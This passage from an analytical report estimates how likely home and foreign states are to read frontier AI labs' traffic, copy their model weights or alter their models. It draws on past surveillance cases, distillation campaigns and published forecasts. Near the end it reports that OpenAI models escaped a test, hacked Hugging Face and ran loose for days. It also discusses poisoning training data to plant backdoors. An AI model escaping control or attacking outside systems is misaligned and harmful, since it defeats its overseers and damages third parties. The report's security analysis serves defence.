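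The past cases support a value of s closer to 80% than to 20%, at least for recent operations. Ten of the fifteen dated cases remain after excluding ANOM and the four police break-ins, which police mostly ended when they chose to. Eight of those ten were still unknown to the public two years after they began. Operations that are still secret can't be on the list, so the true share may be higher. For access under a gag order, s is probably above 95%.

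People can also read too much into the lack of visible signs of theft. In The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI described a security official at a lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, so it may be inaccurate. If it is accurate, the official assumed that a thief would publish a copy of the stolen model, but an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep it hidden.

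### Whether labs should assume that states are already inside

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's much-repeated assumption that the labs are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. Aschenbrenner's own argument was mainly about the near future. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs knew the most important research secrets and that the labs did almost no background checks. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, but thought that stolen GPT-4 weights wouldn't do China much good without the method behind them.

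The deadline for that prediction passed in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether it came true, because ideas can leak without leaving a trace. Aschenbrenner also saw one reason for hope. He thought China's leaders probably hadn't yet made AI their top target.

Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI went further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, and that other powers likely had too. Lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

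It is sensible for a lab to plan as if it has already been penetrated. It would then search old logs, limit what each account can reach and check its models for tampering, and most of that work is useful even if there is no intruder. The claim that labs have in fact been penetrated is much weaker, because "penetrated" could mean that a state has recruited one engineer or that it has copied every model. Harris and Harris cite public incidents such as phishing emails to OpenAI staff, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google and Chinese hackers' theft of a Microsoft key. These show that China tries hard to get into technology companies and often succeeds, but none of them involved a lab's weights.

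It is also unclear whether the anonymous insiders had seen evidence of theft or shared a common suspicion. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders "know the CCP has probably penetrated them", but admitted having no direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

The gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that Chinese developers don't regularly get stolen copies of the latest American weights, since the gap should be smaller if they did. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that people generally put China about seven months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. But these estimates can cover only models that people outside China know about. Alex Stamos, formerly Yahoo's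 head of security, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good models that it kept private.

### Whether strong protection is feasible

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres shows quick progress since then. It relies on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended.

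In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force hoped to give labs the option of SL5 within three years. The current target is 2028 or 2029, so the date has slipped by a year at most.

Putting such a design into practice would be difficult. Going by the ratings that Faisal reported, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rise at least two security levels in two or three years while competing to release models. A state could also try to steal the weights before the work is finished. Even afterwards, the labs would struggle to tell whether the protection worked, because no test can fully imitate a billion-dollar operation that uses undisclosed methods.

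Some people think the labs can't protect their weights from a state without government help. One security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a transformative model if it made this its first priority. *Situational Awareness* says that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. The expert is anonymous and the essay gives no calculation, so this estimate is an opinion. RAND and the SL5 authors also think the strongest protection probably requires government help.

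### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

A state need not risk stealing an American model's weights if its companies can learn enough by using the model. Its companies can also download openly published weights for free, which is one reason Banerjee doubts the value of stolen ones.

The best test of this argument is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude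 Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development and say that it greatly shortens the work and reduces its cost. If so, this cheap route is already very useful to the companies. But the agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies value distillation but not how far behind they would be without it.

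The advisory also contains an apparent error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but it doesn't refute the main accusation.

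Even if the advisory is otherwise right, distillation replaces only some kinds of theft. It gives a company an imitation of a model already on sale, and the reported American lead of six to nine months suggests that imitation hasn't closed the gap. A company can't distil a model it can't use, such as the stronger one Anthropic keeps for its own staff. Distillation also doesn't let a state read other people's conversations or alter the model they use. It therefore lowers the estimate for only one of the six questions, and mostly for models that anyone can already buy.

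### Whether the home state is the likelier intruder

The United States can serve a lab with secret orders, set conditions in its contracts and ask its managers for favours, as it has done with communications firms. Of the ten cases that didn't involve police, six involved American companies. The US government was behind the arrangements at RSA, AT&T and Yahoo, while foreign states are accused of, or likely responsible for, the compromises at Juniper, Twitter and Salt Typhoon's targets. An even split among six cases doesn't show whether a lab's home state or a foreign one is more likely to get access, but a lab that plans only for foreign spies is ignoring the kind of access seen in three of them.

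Harris and Harris take the opposite view, writing that American security agencies "don't constitutionally spy on American companies" or obtain their technology illicitly, whereas China is willing to do both. They argue that China may, at any given time, know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. This might be true of research secrets, but they consider only illicit access, and agencies can often get what they want lawfully. Congress gave AT&T immunity after the company had cooperated, and Yahoo was reportedly under a court order.

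The home state is probably more likely than a foreign state to read a lab's traffic, but less likely to steal its weights. All three American cases gave an agency other people's messages or could have made them easier to read, and none involved taking the company's most valuable property. The US government can also already test the labs' models before release and pay to run them on classified clouds, so it has less reason than China to steal the weights.

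### Published forecasts

Few people have published numbers on weight theft. In April 2025, Dean forecast that China would steal the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and reports a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that security was far from adequate. People who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried than most, and the poll measures their opinions, not the frequency of thefts.

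In the forecast, Dean first assumes that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access secretly work for the other side, based roughly on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. The assumed share rises to 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people at the leading company would have such access, which would mean about twenty compromised employees. The public record contains one engineer accused of spying at OpenAI, so either many spies are hidden or the wartime rate is too high for a modern company.

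Dean also expects the US government to discover the theft within a month. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage is about four months, and several famous cases lasted for years. With a more typical delay, a theft in early 2027 might not be discovered until the second half of the year or much later.

The prediction markets mostly measure the chance that a lab will announce a theft. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of model weights before 2027. This looks far too high. Even if a theft were certain, 41% would be right only if the lab had about a 40% chance of discovering and announcing it within months. One trader, apparently a bot, estimated 18%. Another pointed out that hackers would have to steal weights in particular,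 and that the lab would then have to tell the public.

Other markets are even less informative. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* stood at 50% in December 2025 with only three traders, so we can learn almost nothing from the price.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No state was involved. On 9 September, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* showed a 7% chance, from 14 forecasters, of confirmation that the models had taken any of OpenAI's weights. According to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. That delay is more useful evidence about state access than the forecast, because a lab that takes days to notice its own models escaping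 might also miss a careful spy.

### Estimates for the six questions

The following ranges are judgements based on the past cases, the labs' reported security and each state's likely motives. A reasonable person could give estimates well outside several of them.

| Question | Has happened by December 2026 | Will have happened by the end of 2030 | Grade for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state reads traffic | 80–95% | 90–98% | Very likely |
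| Foreign state reads traffic | 55–80% | 80–95% | Likely |
| Foreign state copies weights | 10–30% | 30–70% | Unlikely, but a serious possibility |
| Foreign state alters a model | 2–10% | 10–30% | Very unlikely |
| Home state copies weights | 2–10% | 5–25% | Very unlikely |
| Home state alters a model | 1–5% | 3–15% | Very unlikely |

The estimate for the home state reading traffic is high even if we assume no wrongdoing. Many of the foreigners whom American agencies want to watch probably use a chatbot, and the law probably lets the agencies collect their conversations from a lab. A lab that received such an order couldn't talk about it, so a lab's silence is almost no evidence either way. A court ruling that labs are outside the surveillance law would lower the estimate considerably. An end to Section 702 collection in 2027 would lower it less, because agencies could still get individual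 orders. The chance that a lab has already secretly searched every user's prompts, as Yahoo reportedly did with email, is much lower, perhaps 10% to 30%.

The condition for a foreign state reading traffic is fairly easy to meet, since it only requires one of several capable states to follow one lab's staff messages for a month, through an employee, a supplier or a hacked account. Given how often states have managed this at communications firms, an estimate of 60% to 85% seems reasonable before considering the silence. An s of 80% lowers it to about 55% to 82%. Proof that a government directed the alleged spying at OpenAI would raise the estimate. A thorough outside search of several labs' records that found no intruders would lower it, provided the records went back far enough.

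The estimate for a foreign state copying weights can be built in steps:

- The chance that at least one capable state has seriously tried since early 2023, when GPT-4 made the labs an obvious target, is perhaps 70% to 90%.
- The chance that such efforts have produced a complete copy is perhaps 15% to 40%. The labs' defences are not meant to stop state agencies, but getting terabytes out is hard and older weights were less worth the trouble.
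- Multiplying these gives about 11% to 36%.
- With an s of 80%, the silence lowers this to about 9% to 31%.

The success rate matters most here because it is the input people know least about. It is also the one that better security can change.

A 10% to 30% chance of theft over almost four years is roughly 3% to 9% a year. The yearly risk will probably rise, because labs are keeping stronger models for their own research and storing weights in more places, and hackers have better AI. Doubling the rate for the next four years, and including the chance that a theft has already happened, gives a probability of about 30% to 68% by the end of 2030. If the leading labs reached SL4 in 2027 and SL5 by 2029, the probability should be near the bottom of that range. A confirmed theft would settle the question, and clear evidence that a state was running an unreleased American model would be almost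 as conclusive.

Altering a model is harder for a foreign state than stealing it, because the change has to survive further training and testing, and the attacker may not be able to check whether it still works. The easiest route may be to plant harmful examples in public data that a lab collects for training, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues leave unsolved. States also have a motive, since The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* lists both sabotage and theft among China's aims. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might steal what it needed from a leading lab and then quietly sabotage the lab's further work. Finding a deliberate backdoor in any widely used model would raise this estimate a lot.

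Secret copying of weights by a lab's home state has no good precedent. The strongest motive for it appeared in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the government feared that the company could change a model the government depended on. But officials could demand a copy in a contract, or Congress could require one by law. Either would make the government more likely to hold weights and less likely to need to take them secretly. Evidence that an agency had copied a model from a classified cloud without permission would sharply raise the estimated likelihood of secret copying.

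The home state is least likely to have altered a model. It would need the help of engineers who could refuse or talk to a reporter, and no court has publicly ruled that an agency can order such a change. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI does take a step in that direction by recommending that labs "subtly alter responses" for users they suspect of distillation. The advice is public, narrow in purpose and optional. But a lab that follows it will have a system for giving chosen users different answers without telling them, and an agency could later ask the lab to add other users.
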